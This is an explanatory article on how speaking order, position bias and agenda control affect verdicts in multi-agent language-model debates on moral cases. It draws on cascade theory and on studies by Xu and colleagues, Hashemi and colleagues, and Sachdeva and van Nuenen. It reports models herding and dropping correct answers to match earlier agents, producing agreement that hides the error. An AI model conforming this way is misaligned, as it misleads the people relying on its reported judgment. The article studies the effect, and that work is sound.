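# Speaking Order, Position Bias and Agenda Control in Simulated Moral Deliberation

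## What a simulated deliberation is and where order enters it

In a simulated deliberation, several language models, or several copies of one, discuss a question and give a joint answer, called the verdict. A language model is a program that writes by continuing the text it receives. Each participant, or agent, has its own written instructions, which may give it a moral view to argue from. In a moral case, the verdict is usually a short label such as "permissible" or "wrong".

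Computer scientists call the general technique multi-agent debate, and most use it for questions with checkable answers. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of 141 studies, reports that most of the work concerns general knowledge, mathematics or formal reasoning. In ethics, where people often cannot agree on the right answer, a panel is appealing because it at least allows several moral theories to be considered. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes an automated "moral parliament" for steering AI systems. Each moral theory receives delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. The simulated delegates deliberate, negotiate and vote, and the AI system acts on the result. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) built a working panel called ADEPT, in which six agents with different moral or professional outlooks debate how hospitals should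 allocate scarce ventilators.

Whoever sets up such a panel has to put the agents and their arguments in some order. One agent speaks first and another speaks last, and if a judge reads the arguments, one of them comes first on the page. Experiments show that speaking order can change moral verdicts, yet according to the same survey, few studies control or even report it.

### The promise case

In one example, a woman has promised to help a friend move house at two o'clock, and he has hired a van for the afternoon. On the way, she finds a stranger who has fallen off a bicycle and badly hurt a wrist. Nobody else is around, her phone is dead, and the trip to a clinic will take up the afternoon. She drives the stranger there. Was it permissible to break the promise?

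Most philosophers would want to know more about the stakes. As Liberman (2020) notes, it is widely accepted that a promise creates a *pro tanto* obligation, which counts for something but gives way to a more important conflicting obligation. Philosophers disagree about what can outweigh a promise and why. The panel has three agents.

- **The consequentialist** judges the act by its results. It compares the stranger's pain and risk with the friend's wasted afternoon, the van hire and some loss of trust. Promises sit awkwardly with this view because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a promise binds the promiser to one particular person, whereas a duty such as not harming people is owed equally to everyone.
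- **The Kantian** judges the act by the principle behind it. On the reading of Kant that the philosopher W. D. Ross attacked, which the lecture notes *A Case of Value Pluralism* summarise, strict duties such as truth-telling allow no exception for the sake of relieving distress. Ross thought this too counterintuitive to accept. The Kantian agent accepts it, and extends it to promises.
- **The contractualist** asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permitted the act. It has to weigh the friend's complaint against the stranger's, and there is more than one way to describe the friend's. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, distinguishes accounts on which a promise-breaker violates the rules of a useful or fair social practice from accounts on which the wrong falls directly on the person whose expectations come to nothing.

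The consequentialist will probably answer "permissible" and the Kantian "wrong". The contractualist could give either answer. If the other two hold their positions and the panel decides by majority, anything that changes the contractualist's answer also changes the panel's.

### One run, step by step

The run begins with the instructions. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) supplies ready-made texts that happen to mention promises. Its Kantian text lists breaking a promise among the acts that are "wrong in themselves". Its text for an act-utilitarian, a consequentialist who judges each act by the total well-being it produces, states that "no act is forbidden in itself". Zohny's specifications are more detailed and forbid certain arguments. The Kantian on that panel must not treat consequences as decisive, and the consequentialist must not appeal to intrinsic rights without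 showing what good they do.

Instructions also cover procedure. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) list the allowed verdicts and limit each explanation to two paragraphs. They let agents change their minds but tell them to put the correct verdict ahead of consensus.

The agents then give their opening statements. Suppose the consequentialist goes first. The model receives that agent's instructions and the case, and responds roughly that breaking the promise was permissible because the stranger gains more than the friend loses. The Kantian's input contains its own instructions, the case and the consequentialist's statement. It answers "wrong", and may well spend half its statement disputing the comparison of harms, a topic it might never have raised by itself. The contractualist goes third, so its input includes both earlier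 statements.

A model produces a statement one fragment at a time, where a fragment is a word or part of one. Given all the text in its input, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the statement is complete. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At zero, the software takes the most probable fragment each time. At higher values, it draws partly at random, so two runs of the same panel can end differently.

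The agent usually has no other record of the discussion. In about 95% of the debate designs in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, agents can draw only on the current debate, and designers usually do this by pasting the earlier arguments into the prompt. So the model generates the Kantian's opening from a prompt that includes the consequentialist's, and the contractualist's from a prompt that includes both. Changing an opening changes the probabilities for everything after it, though not necessarily by enough to alter a verdict.

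Then the agents reply to one another. ADEPT has a single round of rebuttals before a secret ballot. Other designs run longer. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) has three agents each speak once per round for four rounds, for a total of twelve statements per debate.

The last step is the verdict rule, which turns the discussion into one answer. There are three common kinds.

- **Majority.** The verdict is the one that most agents give in their final statements. Xu and colleagues use this rule, and three is the smallest panel on which it works well.
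- **Consensus.** The agents continue until enough of them agree, or until they reach a limit on the number of rounds.
- **Judge.** A further language model, the judge model, reads the final statements or the whole transcript and decides.

Of the surveyed designs that specify how they reach an answer, 46% use a majority vote and 21% require consensus. A judge makes the final decision in 39% of all the surveyed designs.

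The details of these rules can make speaking order matter in ways that are easy to miss. Kaesberg (2024) wrote software to compare the rules for *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*. Under its consensus rule, each agent agrees or disagrees with the statement just before its own, and once enough agents in a row have agreed, the last one writes the final answer. Under its voting rules, a tie leads to another round of discussion, and if the agents reach the round limit without a winner, the first agent's solution stands. A panel split between "permissible", "wrong" and "it depends" could therefore end up with the opening speaker's view by default.

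### Round-robin and synchronous debate

The run above was a round-robin debate, where agents speak one after another and each sees everything said before its turn. The main alternative is synchronous debate, where all agents answer at once and see the others' answers only afterwards. In the synchronous format described in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent's first statement depends on the question and the agent's instructions. From the second round on, its statements also depend on its history and on what the others wrote in the previous round.

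The two formats compare as follows for the promise case, with the consequentialist first and the contractualist last. Every input also contains the case and the agent's own instructions.

| Turn | Statements in the input, round-robin | Statements in the input, synchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist, round 1 | none | none |
| Kantian, round 1 | consequentialist's opening | none |
| Contractualist, round 1 | both earlier openings | none |
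| Consequentialist, round 2 | all three openings | all three openings |
| Kantian, round 2 | all openings, consequentialist's reply | all three openings |
| Contractualist, round 2 | all openings, both earlier replies | all three openings |

In the synchronous column, the rows within a round are identical, so nobody speaks first. In the round-robin column, the imbalance never disappears. By the second round, the consequentialist has read the others' statements, but its own opening helped to shape them.

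The difference grows when a debate stops at the first agreement, as in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's design. If the Kantian and the contractualist both go along with the consequentialist's opening verdict, a round-robin debate ends after three statements, and the consequentialist never has to answer an objection. A synchronous debate can stop that early only if all three agents reach the same verdict without reading each other's statements.

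Both formats are common: 42% of the surveyed designs are sequential, 47% are simultaneous and 8% mix the two. In a variant that Kaesberg calls relay, agents keep the round-robin order but see only the answer immediately before their own, so the contractualist would see the consequentialist's argument only as far as the Kantian had repeated it.

### Four places where order enters

A **first-speaker effect** is any extra influence on the verdict that an agent gains by going before the others. Xu and colleagues point out that in a round-robin debate, only the first agent's first statement is independent of the others. If the consequentialist opens, the panel starts by comparing harms, whereas if the Kantian opens, it starts with what a promise is, and the injured wrist comes in later as a possible excuse.

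The final speaker can answer everyone, and in the closing round it gets no reply. Its words are also the most recent text when the voting or judging starts. A last-word effect is any extra influence that comes from speaking, or being read, last. It opposes the first-speaker effect, and we can't tell from the set-up alone which will be stronger.

Synchronous debate does not remove order altogether, because three statements written at the same moment must still be put in some sequence for a judge to read. The judge may favour an answer because of its place in that sequence, which is called position bias. The agents could have the same bias when they read one another's statements between rounds. Xu and colleagues distinguish position bias from the effect of speaking order. Changing the speaking order leads later agents to write different statements, whereas rearranging finished statements leaves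 their wording unchanged.

**Which option or question comes first.** The agenda is the set of options or questions the panel must decide and the order in which it takes them. The panel on the promise case might have three options: she should have kept the promise, she could break it if she then paid for the van, or she could break it and owe nothing. If the agents vote on these two at a time, someone must choose which pair goes first. Or the panel might split the case into smaller questions, such as whether the promise still bound her and whether the stranger's need was serious enough to override it. Agenda effects can arise even in a committee of people whose views never change, so they do not depend on any quirk of language models.

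### Changing the order and nothing else

To measure the effect of speaking order, an experimenter has to change only the order and keep everything else the same: the models and their settings, the moral views, the wording of the case, the number of rounds and the verdict rule. Zohny's two ventilator debates kept the scenario and the options the same but changed two of the six panel members, so comparing them tests the effect of panel membership, not speaking order.

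With three agents there are six possible sequences, and moving one agent can change how the other two are placed relative to each other. Xu and colleagues deal with this by keeping two agents together as a block and placing the third before or after them. The conversation will differ between the two versions, and they count that difference as part of the effect. This seems right, since an early turn influences a late one by changing the conversation.

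Changing the speaking order can change other things too, unless the experimenter controls for them. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's round-robin format, each agent's instructions include whether it will go first or second, so reversing the order also changes the instructions. If a judge reads the transcript from top to bottom, the last speaker's text also comes last, which confounds speaking order with position bias. Taking a majority vote over the agents' final statements avoids this second problem.

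The natural measure of the result is the order swing: the difference in the probability of a verdict between the two speaking orders that differ most, with everything else fixed. In symbols, if *P*(*v* | *s*) is the probability of verdict *v* under speaking order *s*, then

order swing = max *P*(*v* | *s*) − min *P*(*v* | *s*), taken over all orders *s*.

For example, if the panel answers "permissible" in 70% of runs under the most favourable order and 45% under the least favourable, the order swing is 25 percentage points.

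Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. The rise from 45% to 70% is 25 percentage points, which is easy to confuse with the relative increase of about 56%.

Some studies report odds instead. The odds of a verdict are the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it does not, *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 70% means odds of 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33, and 45% means odds of about 0.82. The order that gives 70% therefore multiplies the odds of "permissible" by about 2.85, which is the odds ratio. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below. Multiplying the odds by a number adds that number's logarithm to the log-odds, so the same change is an increase of about 1.05. Sachdeva and van Nuenen use log-odds for two tendencies, an agent's inertia (repeating the verdict it gave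 before) and its conformity (moving towards verdicts that others have already given).

The order swing that an odds ratio implies depends on how close the case was to begin with. If a panel answers "permissible" 45% of the time, multiplying the odds by 2.85 raises that to 70%. If it already answers "permissible" 95% of the time, perhaps because the stranger is bleeding heavily, the same multiplication raises it only to about 98%.

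## How the first speaker influences those who follow

Psychologists studied the advantage of speaking first in human groups long before language models could debate. They call the first member to argue for a definite answer the first advocate. *Group Discussion and First Advocacy Effects* (Weisband, 1992) examined first advocacy in groups that met in person and groups that communicated by computer. In a separate experiment, each group had one high-status member and three low-status members. When these groups met face to face, first advocates had more influence than later ones, and the high-status member was more often the first advocate. When they used email, high- and low-status members shared the role and influence was more equal.

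In an ordinary meeting, it is hard to tell how much of the first advocate's influence comes from timing, because senior people may both speak sooner and carry more weight. The designer of a simulated panel can isolate the effect of timing by putting the same agent first in one run and last in the next.

Speaking first also seems to protect the speaker from other people's errors. When people discuss an event they have witnessed, they sometimes pick up false details from one another and later report them as their own memories. People who spoke first in such discussions made this mistake less often than those who did not.

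Whether the opening speakers offer a verdict or a reason also matters. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which groups had to choose among three candidates. Each member held some information that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. Groups that began by exchanging preferences did worse, because members then paid less attention to the relevant information. Mojzisch, one of the researchers, said that 90% of group discussions start this way. Many simulated debates also start with preferences. Xu and colleagues told their agents to return an answer followed by a brief justification, so each agent committed to an option before giving any reason for it.

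### When it is rational to ignore your own evidence

People sometimes follow an earlier speaker for good reasons rather than out of timidity or laziness. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that perfectly rational people can copy one another and reach the wrong answer, even when their combined evidence is enough to reach the right one.

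In the basic model, people choose in a fixed order between two options, one of which is right for everyone. Each person has a private clue that is more likely to be right than wrong, and can see what earlier people chose but not their clues.

Suppose five agents must settle a factual question in the promise case, whether the stranger's wrist is broken. Before any clues, the chances are even. Each agent gets a clue that is right 70% of the time, so a clue indicating a break multiplies the odds of a break by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and a clue indicating no break divides them by the same amount. The wrist is not broken, but the first two agents happen to get misleading clues.

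The first agent says "broken", and everyone can infer its clue. The second agent's clue agrees, which brings the odds of "broken" to 2.33 × 2.33, or a probability of 84%, so it says "broken" as well. If its clue had disagreed, the two clues would have cancelled out, and in the model it would have tossed a coin.

The third agent's clue indicates that the wrist is not broken. The third agent knows the first agent's clue for certain, but the second agent may have chosen its verdict by tossing a coin. The second agent would say "broken" with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 if the wrist is broken and 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65 if it is not, so its verdict multiplies the odds of a break by only 0.85/0.65, or 1.31. Together the first two verdicts give odds of 3.05. The third agent's own clue cuts the odds to 1.31, a probability of 57%, so the rational answer is still "broken".

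The fourth agent can work out that the third would have said "broken" whatever its clue, so the third verdict gives it no evidence. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third was, and so is the fifth.

| Agent | Private clue | Earlier verdicts | Probability of a break, given both | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | none | 70% | broken |
| 2 | broken | 1 × broken | 84% | broken |
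| 3 | not broken | 2 × broken | 57% | broken |
| 4 | not broken | 3 × broken | 57% | broken |
| 5 | not broken | 4 × broken | 57% | broken |

From the third agent onwards, this is a cascade. If the agents had shown one another their clues, the fifth would have counted two for a break and three against, put the probability of a break at 30%, and said "not broken". If the same five clues had arrived in reverse order, all five agents would have given the right answer.

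A longer line of agents does not help much. In a later survey, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, give the probability that a cascade settles on the right answer when each clue is right with probability *p*:

*p*(*p* + 1) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²)

At *p* = 0.7 this is 75%, slightly better than the 70% for one agent alone. Three agents who voted without hearing one another would be right 78% of the time.

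Under the same assumptions, a panel of three that decides by majority shows a first-speaker effect. If the agents vote independently, the panel's verdict matches any given agent's clue 79% of the time. If they speak in turn, it matches the first agent's clue 89.5% of the time and each of the others' only 68.5% of the time. The first agent has more influence because it votes before hearing the others, who then treat its vote as evidence. No agent in the model is biased towards early speakers.

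In the model, if the best-informed agent decides first, everyone else copies it, however slight its advantage, and the group uses only one clue. An expert who decides later can break a mistaken cascade, because it has more reason to trust its own information. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be best for the least informed to decide first. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, used a similar order, voting from least to most senior. Bikhchandani and colleagues report similar voting orders in US Navy courts.

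### One strong agent and two weak ones

Language models seem to do better with the opposite arrangement. Xu and colleagues formed panels of one strong agent and two copies of a weak one. They used seven models to make ten weak–strong pairs, such as GPT-4o mini with Gemini 3 Flash. The strong agent spoke either first or last.

The multiple-choice questions came from four standard tests: MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects; GPQA Diamond, on graduate-level science; SuperGPQA, which spans 285 disciplines; and AQuA-RAT, on algebra. Each pair answered about 200 questions from each test in both speaking orders, at a temperature of zero.

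To measure influence, the researchers first had each model answer every question alone. They then kept only the questions on which the strong and weak models had disagreed and the debate had ended with one of their two answers. The strong agent's influence is the percentage of these questions on which the panel ended with its original answer. Because only about 45% of questions met these conditions, a change in influence corresponds to a smaller change across all verdicts.

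Agents' solo answers are a better baseline than their first statements in a debate, which may already be concessions. In one debate, the question was how engineers choose the dimensions of a key, the small piece of metal that locks a wheel to a shaft. Alone, the strong model correctly answered "the diameter of the shaft". After two weak agents had answered "the thickness of the key", it gave their answer too. It never mentioned the shaft's diameter, and the panel kept the wrong answer for all four rounds, so someone reading only the transcript would see full agreement.

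On average, the strong agent prevailed in 79.8% of the disagreements when it spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. It did better speaking first in all 40 combinations of model pair and test, but the size of the difference varied widely. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the strong model and its Lite version as the weak one, the strong agent prevailed in 80% of disagreements on SuperGPQA when it spoke first and 22% when it spoke last. In another combination, the difference was almost zero.

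| Test | Influence, strong agent first | Influence, strong agent last | Accuracy, strong agent first | Accuracy, strong agent last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT | 81% | 73% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 82% | 63% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75% | 54% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA | 81% | 45% | 54.0% | 49.3% |

Speaking order mattered most on the tests that the panels found hardest. Agents may defer more when they are unsure, but the tests also differ in subject and number of options. Four tests are too few to separate these explanations.

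Accuracy changed much less than influence. It averaged 68.8% with the strong agent first and 66.4% with it last, and the panel was more accurate with the strong agent last in eight of the 40 combinations. Changing which side wins a disagreement affects accuracy only if one side is right. Both orders also beat the strong model alone, which scored 62.3%, so the weak agents contributed to the panel's accuracy.

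These results show why the cascade model's advice about experts can fail, though they do not refute the model. In the model, an expert who speaks late knows how good its own information is and gives it the right weight. Xu and colleagues did not give their strong agents this knowledge. The prompt presented the other agents' answers as "additional advice" and asked for an updated answer, but did not say that the advice came from weaker models.

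Speaking order mattered less as the capability gap between the strong and weak agents grew. On average, the strong agents scored 21 percentage points higher than the weak ones when working alone, and at that gap, speaking first added 21 points of influence. The benefit fell by about 0.39 points for each further point of capability gap, because a much stronger agent kept more influence even when it spoke last. Extrapolating to agents of equal ability, speaking first would add about 29 points, though even the most closely matched pair was about eight points apart on average. The equal-ability case is relevant to moral panels, which often consist of copies of one model with different instructions.

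### Position or majority pressure?

Xu and colleagues call their result a first-speaker bias, but a strong agent that speaks last may also face a majority. The two weak agents that speak before it are copies of the same model, so they will often have given the same answer, which the strong agent can then either accept or oppose. When the strong agent speaks first, it may be able to build a majority of its own. If the first weak agent adopts its answer, the second faces two matching answers.

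Models are influenced by other agents' answers when they see them before giving their own. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments on this effect. In one, by Zhu and colleagues, models conformed more when there were more unanimous peers and when those peers sounded more confident. In another, by Qu and colleagues, wrong answers from peers led models to make harmful changes more than correct answers led them to make helpful ones.

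The two speaking orders that Xu and colleagues compared cannot separate the effect of speaking last from the effect of being outnumbered. An experiment could separate them by having the strong agent speak last after two agents who disagree with each other. It could also use debates between only two agents, where no majority can form before the second agent speaks. Putting the strong agent in the middle would also help, since it would have heard only one opposing answer before speaking.

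The distinction doesn't matter in practice to someone arranging one strong agent and two identical weak ones, because the order changes the outcome by about as much as Xu and colleagues found, whatever the mechanism. But the distinction matters a lot in the promise case. If the contractualist goes last, it will probably have heard the consequentialist say "permissible" and the Kantian say "wrong". It then has no majority to join, so the 21-point figure could be much too high. If the first two speakers agree, the contractualist is in nearly the same position as the strong agent in the experiment.

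The strong agent won most of its disagreements with the two weak agents after discussion, even when it spoke last. The weak agents would have outvoted it every time if the agents had simply voted with their solo answers. The strong agent's ability, or the quality of its arguments, therefore mattered more than the speaking order.

### Making the last speaker less agreeable

Xu and colleagues also tried to use personality instructions to restore the strong agent's influence while keeping it in last place. An agent with low agreeableness had to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and keep its answer unless it met strong counter-evidence. An agent with high agreeableness had to accommodate the others and lean towards compromise.

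| Change to the instructions, strong agent last | Change in strong agent's influence (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.8 | −2.4 |

Making the strong agent less agreeable recovered nearly half the influence it had lost by speaking last, and about 70% of the lost accuracy. In the debate about the shaft, the less agreeable version kept its correct answer and explained the error in the other answer. Both weak agents changed their answers in the next round.

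When the researchers also made the weak agents more agreeable, the strong agent's influence rose further, from 68.4% to 71.4%, but accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. The weak agents were sometimes right, and a panel that always defers to its best member loses their corrections. Instructions about extraversion mainly changed how much the agents wrote and had no consistent effect on which agent's view prevailed.

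The cascade model gives a reason why stubbornness can help a group. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a second agent who slightly overestimates its accuracy. When its clue conflicts with the first verdict, it follows its clue instead of tossing a coin, so later agents can infer its clue from its verdict. In the three-agent example, where clues are right 70% of the time, this change raises the panel's accuracy from 74% to 78%, the same as if everyone had voted independently.

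This remedy is harder to apply to a moral panel. Xu and colleagues knew which agent was stronger because the questions had correct answers. If the designer of the promise panel tells only the Kantian to resist changing its mind, the panel will move towards "wrong", and there is no answer key to check whether that is an improvement. Giving every agent the same instruction would at least avoid favouring one theory, but Xu and colleagues did not test that.

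### Songs chosen in sequence

In a group of three agents, the first speaker can influence only two others. Hashemi and colleagues studied early influence in populations of hundreds, using a design from Music Lab, a well-known experiment on people. In the original, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let participants download songs by unknown bands. Only some participants saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers ran eight separate "worlds" with visible counts, all starting from zero, to see whether the same songs would become popular each time.

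Hashemi and colleagues replaced the listeners with language-model agents and the recordings with the titles and lyrics of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent had a short description of a person, including favourite kinds of music. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. For each of 13 models, there was one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no recommendation counts, and 16 worlds of 720 agents, who saw counts that were updated after each agent. The songs appeared in random order in half of these 16 worlds and with the most recommended first in the other half.

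The researchers then measured how far the recommendations in each world departed from independent judgment. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares each song's share of recommendations *p* with its share *q* in the independent world:

*D* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. If there were only two songs, each with half of the independent recommendations, a world where recommendations split 90 to 10 would have a divergence of about 0.37.

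The models' average divergence was about nine times that of the human participants when the songs were in random order, and about four times when they were sorted by popularity. Even with the same model and the same songs, different songs became hits in different worlds. In the independent condition, by contrast, random halves of the population had nearly identical tastes.

To see how much early choices mattered, the researchers compared each song's share among the first 30 agents with its share among all later agents. They also compared the final shares with those in the independent world, which indicate each song's appeal without social influence. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relationship.

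| Population | Song order | Correlation of first 30 with later choices | Correlation of independent world with final shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | not by popularity | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 13 models, average | not by popularity | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Humans | by popularity | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 13 models, average | by popularity | 0.91 | 0.47 |

For the models, the first 4% of agents predicted later choices better than the songs' own appeal did. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. When songs were listed in order of popularity, the choices of its first 30 agents had a correlation of 0.998 with later shares, while the songs' independent appeal had a correlation of only 0.118. Shared taste explains some of the agreement between early and late agents, because copies of one model tend to like the same songs, but it can't explain why separate worlds ended up with different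 favourites.

People also recovered from a bad start better than the models did. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, choices matched the songs' independent appeal more closely in the second half than in the first. Some model worlds moved towards independent judgment and others away from it, and the average change was close to zero when the list was ordered by popularity. A run with more than 720 agents might have produced a correction.

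More capable models followed the crowd less. With songs in order of popularity, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its divergence was −0.85, and GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did. The correlation was weaker, at −0.55, when the order was random. This fits with Xu and colleagues' finding that stronger agents resist influence better when they speak last, but even the more capable models did not reliably correct early mistakes.

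The comparison with people is only rough. Human participants listened to recordings, chose how many songs to sample and decided what to download, while the agents read lyrics, always sampled four songs and made recommendations. The comparison between models is more reliable because all the models did the same task.

### From counts to arguments

An agent that sees only a recommendation count learns what others chose but not why. In a deliberation, agents can also read one another's reasons, and in the cascade model this changes the outcome. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if everyone can see the clues as well as the choices, the evidence keeps accumulating and a long enough line of agents almost certainly settles on the right answer. An agent that reads arguments might also notice that two earlier speakers relied on the same consideration, and count it only once.

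Language models may not use reasons this well. In the debate about the shaft, the strong agent dropped its correct answer even though it could read both weak agents' justifications, which were brief and nearly identical. Showing an agent the reasons for a verdict does not guarantee that it will weigh them separately from the verdict.

The song experiment also differed from most deliberations because an agent could recommend only songs it had first picked from the list, so an unpopular song might never be considered. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four, with the list in order of popularity, average divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Agents on a three-member panel can read everything and return to a neglected point in a later round. The song agents acted once and never had to answer anyone. But an opening argument can still determine which considerations the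 others discuss.

Group size also matters, because a small early lead can grow through hundreds of later choices in a population of 720, while only two agents can follow the first speaker on a panel of three. The correlations from the song experiment are therefore of little use for estimating how often a moral verdict would change on such a panel.

The biggest difference from the cascade model may be the agents' goals. In that model, everyone is looking for the same right answer, so one agent's verdict is evidence for another. A Kantian agent told to apply Kant's theory has a different task from a consequentialist, so hearing "permissible" from the consequentialist gives it little reason to think that Kant would agree. A contractualist agent has more room to change its verdict, because its theory leaves the case open. How much such agents follow one another has to be measured in moral debates,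 as Sachdeva and van Nuenen did when they estimated conformity.

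## How turn order changes moral verdicts in model debates

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), whose paper first appeared as *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, took their cases from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. They collected 3,272 posts from early 2025, recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training, and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most.

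The agents chose among five verdicts, which follow the forum's own labels. "At fault" blames the author of the post, while "not at fault" clears the author and blames the other party. The agents could also answer that both were to blame, that nobody was, or that the post left out too much to decide. The agents were GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. None of them had a moral theory to argue for, so any difference in outlook came from the models themselves.

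Each pair of models debated every case synchronously, and then twice in round-robin format so that each model went first once. All three models also debated together in all six speaking orders. A debate ended when all the models in it gave the same verdict, or after four rounds without agreement.

### Compliant in one format, stubborn in the other

Speaking order strongly affected how often two models agreed in the first round. The last column of the table shows how often the same two models agreed when neither had read the other's answer.

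| First speaker | Second speaker | Agreed in round 1, round-robin | Agreed in round 1, synchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | GPT-4.1 | nearly 90% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | Claude | about 40% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini | about 90% | 54% |
| Claude | Gemini | about 90% | 53% |

When Claude and GPT-4.1 answered independently, they disagreed on about a third of the cases. When GPT-4.1 answered after reading Claude's statement, they disagreed on only about a tenth. Reading the statement therefore seems to have turned disagreement into agreement in roughly a quarter of all cases, and those debates ended before anyone had stated the opposing view.

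The 40% figure is odd. If GPT-4.1's verdict had no effect on Claude's, the two should have agreed about as often as they did in synchronous debate. Claude may tend to dispute a verdict it has just read, or the round-robin instructions alone may have shifted its verdicts. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

In synchronous debate, GPT-4.1 changed its opening verdict much less often than its opponents did. It changed in 3.1% of cases against Claude and 0.6% (six of 1,000) against Gemini, while Claude changed in 28.2% of cases against GPT-4.1 and Gemini in 41.2%. These percentages include the many debates that ended after the first round, before either model could revise its verdict. Among debates with GPT-4.1 that reached a second round, Claude changed its verdict about 83% of the time and Gemini about 89%.

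When GPT-4.1 spoke second, it readily adopted Claude's verdicts, even though it seemed the most independent of the three models in the synchronous debates.

### The inertia and conformity model

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a single statistical model to the debates in both formats. For each agent in each round, it gives every possible verdict *v* a score:

score(*v*) = *θ* + *φ* + *α* · *same* + *γ*prev · *n*prev + *γ*within · *n*within

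- *θ* is the language model's general preference for that verdict. GPT-4.1, for example, favours "not at fault" much more than the others do.
- *φ* is the effect of the case. Without this term, two models that agreed because the case was easy would look as if one had followed the other.
- *α* is inertia. It applies only if the agent gave this verdict in the previous round, when *same* equals 1. Otherwise *same* is 0.
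- *γ*prev is conformity to earlier rounds, multiplied by the number of times the verdict appeared in them.
- *γ*within is conformity within the round, multiplied by the number of agents who have already given the verdict in the current round. In synchronous debate that number is always zero.

The model turns each verdict's score into a probability by raising *e* to the power of the score and dividing by the sum of these values for all five verdicts. Adding to one verdict's score adds the same amount to its log-odds, so the table below gives the estimates as odds ratios. It also includes DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen paired with each of the other three in a follow-up experiment.

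| Model | Inertia: odds ratio for repeating its own last verdict | Odds ratio per matching verdict in earlier rounds | Odds ratio per matching verdict in the current round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.9 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Suppose GPT-4.1 would have a 20% probability of calling the author at fault if it spoke first. The odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. If one earlier speaker has just given that verdict, the odds become 0.25 × 9.20 = 2.30, a probability of about 70%. After two such speakers, the odds are 0.25 × 9.20 × 9.20 = 21.2, a probability of about 95%.

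| Earlier speakers this round who said "at fault" | GPT-4.1 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| one | 70% | 57% | 20% |
| two | 95% | 87% | 21% |

The bottom row depends on the assumption that a second matching verdict adds as much to the score as the first. DeepSeek-V3.2 moves in the opposite direction, since one earlier "at fault" verdict lowers its probability of answering "at fault" from 20% to 11%.

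These effects help explain why GPT-4.1 behaves differently in the two debate formats. In a synchronous debate, it has already given its own verdict by the time it reads another agent's, and its inertia (8.31) is much stronger than the effect of a verdict from an earlier round (1.30). In a round-robin debate, the second speaker has no verdict of its own to repeat in the first round, and the verdict it has just read multiplies the odds that it gives the same verdict by 9.20.

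This may mean that GPT-4.1 is easy to influence until it has committed to a verdict. Commitment is probably not the whole explanation, because it also revised its verdicts more often in round-robin debates than in synchronous ones. But many round-robin debates ended in the first round, so the estimate of within-round conformity relies heavily on agents that had not yet committed to a verdict.

The within-round term greatly improves the model's fit. Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared versions of the model using the Akaike information criterion, which is lower for a closer fit and higher for extra parameters. Adding a term for earlier rounds to a version with inertia but no conformity lowered the criterion by about 620. Adding the separate within-round term lowered it by a further 3,280, and letting each language model have its own conformity estimates lowered it by another 3,630.

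The exact size of the effect is less certain. GPT-4.1's within-round odds ratio fell from about 9 to about 6 when the researchers allowed for other similarities among statements in the same debate. At the lower ratio, one earlier speaker would still raise a 20% chance to 61%.

### Three speakers

With three models in the debate, almost every case ended in consensus. When Claude spoke first, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round with the panel adopting Claude's opening verdict, regardless of which model spoke second.

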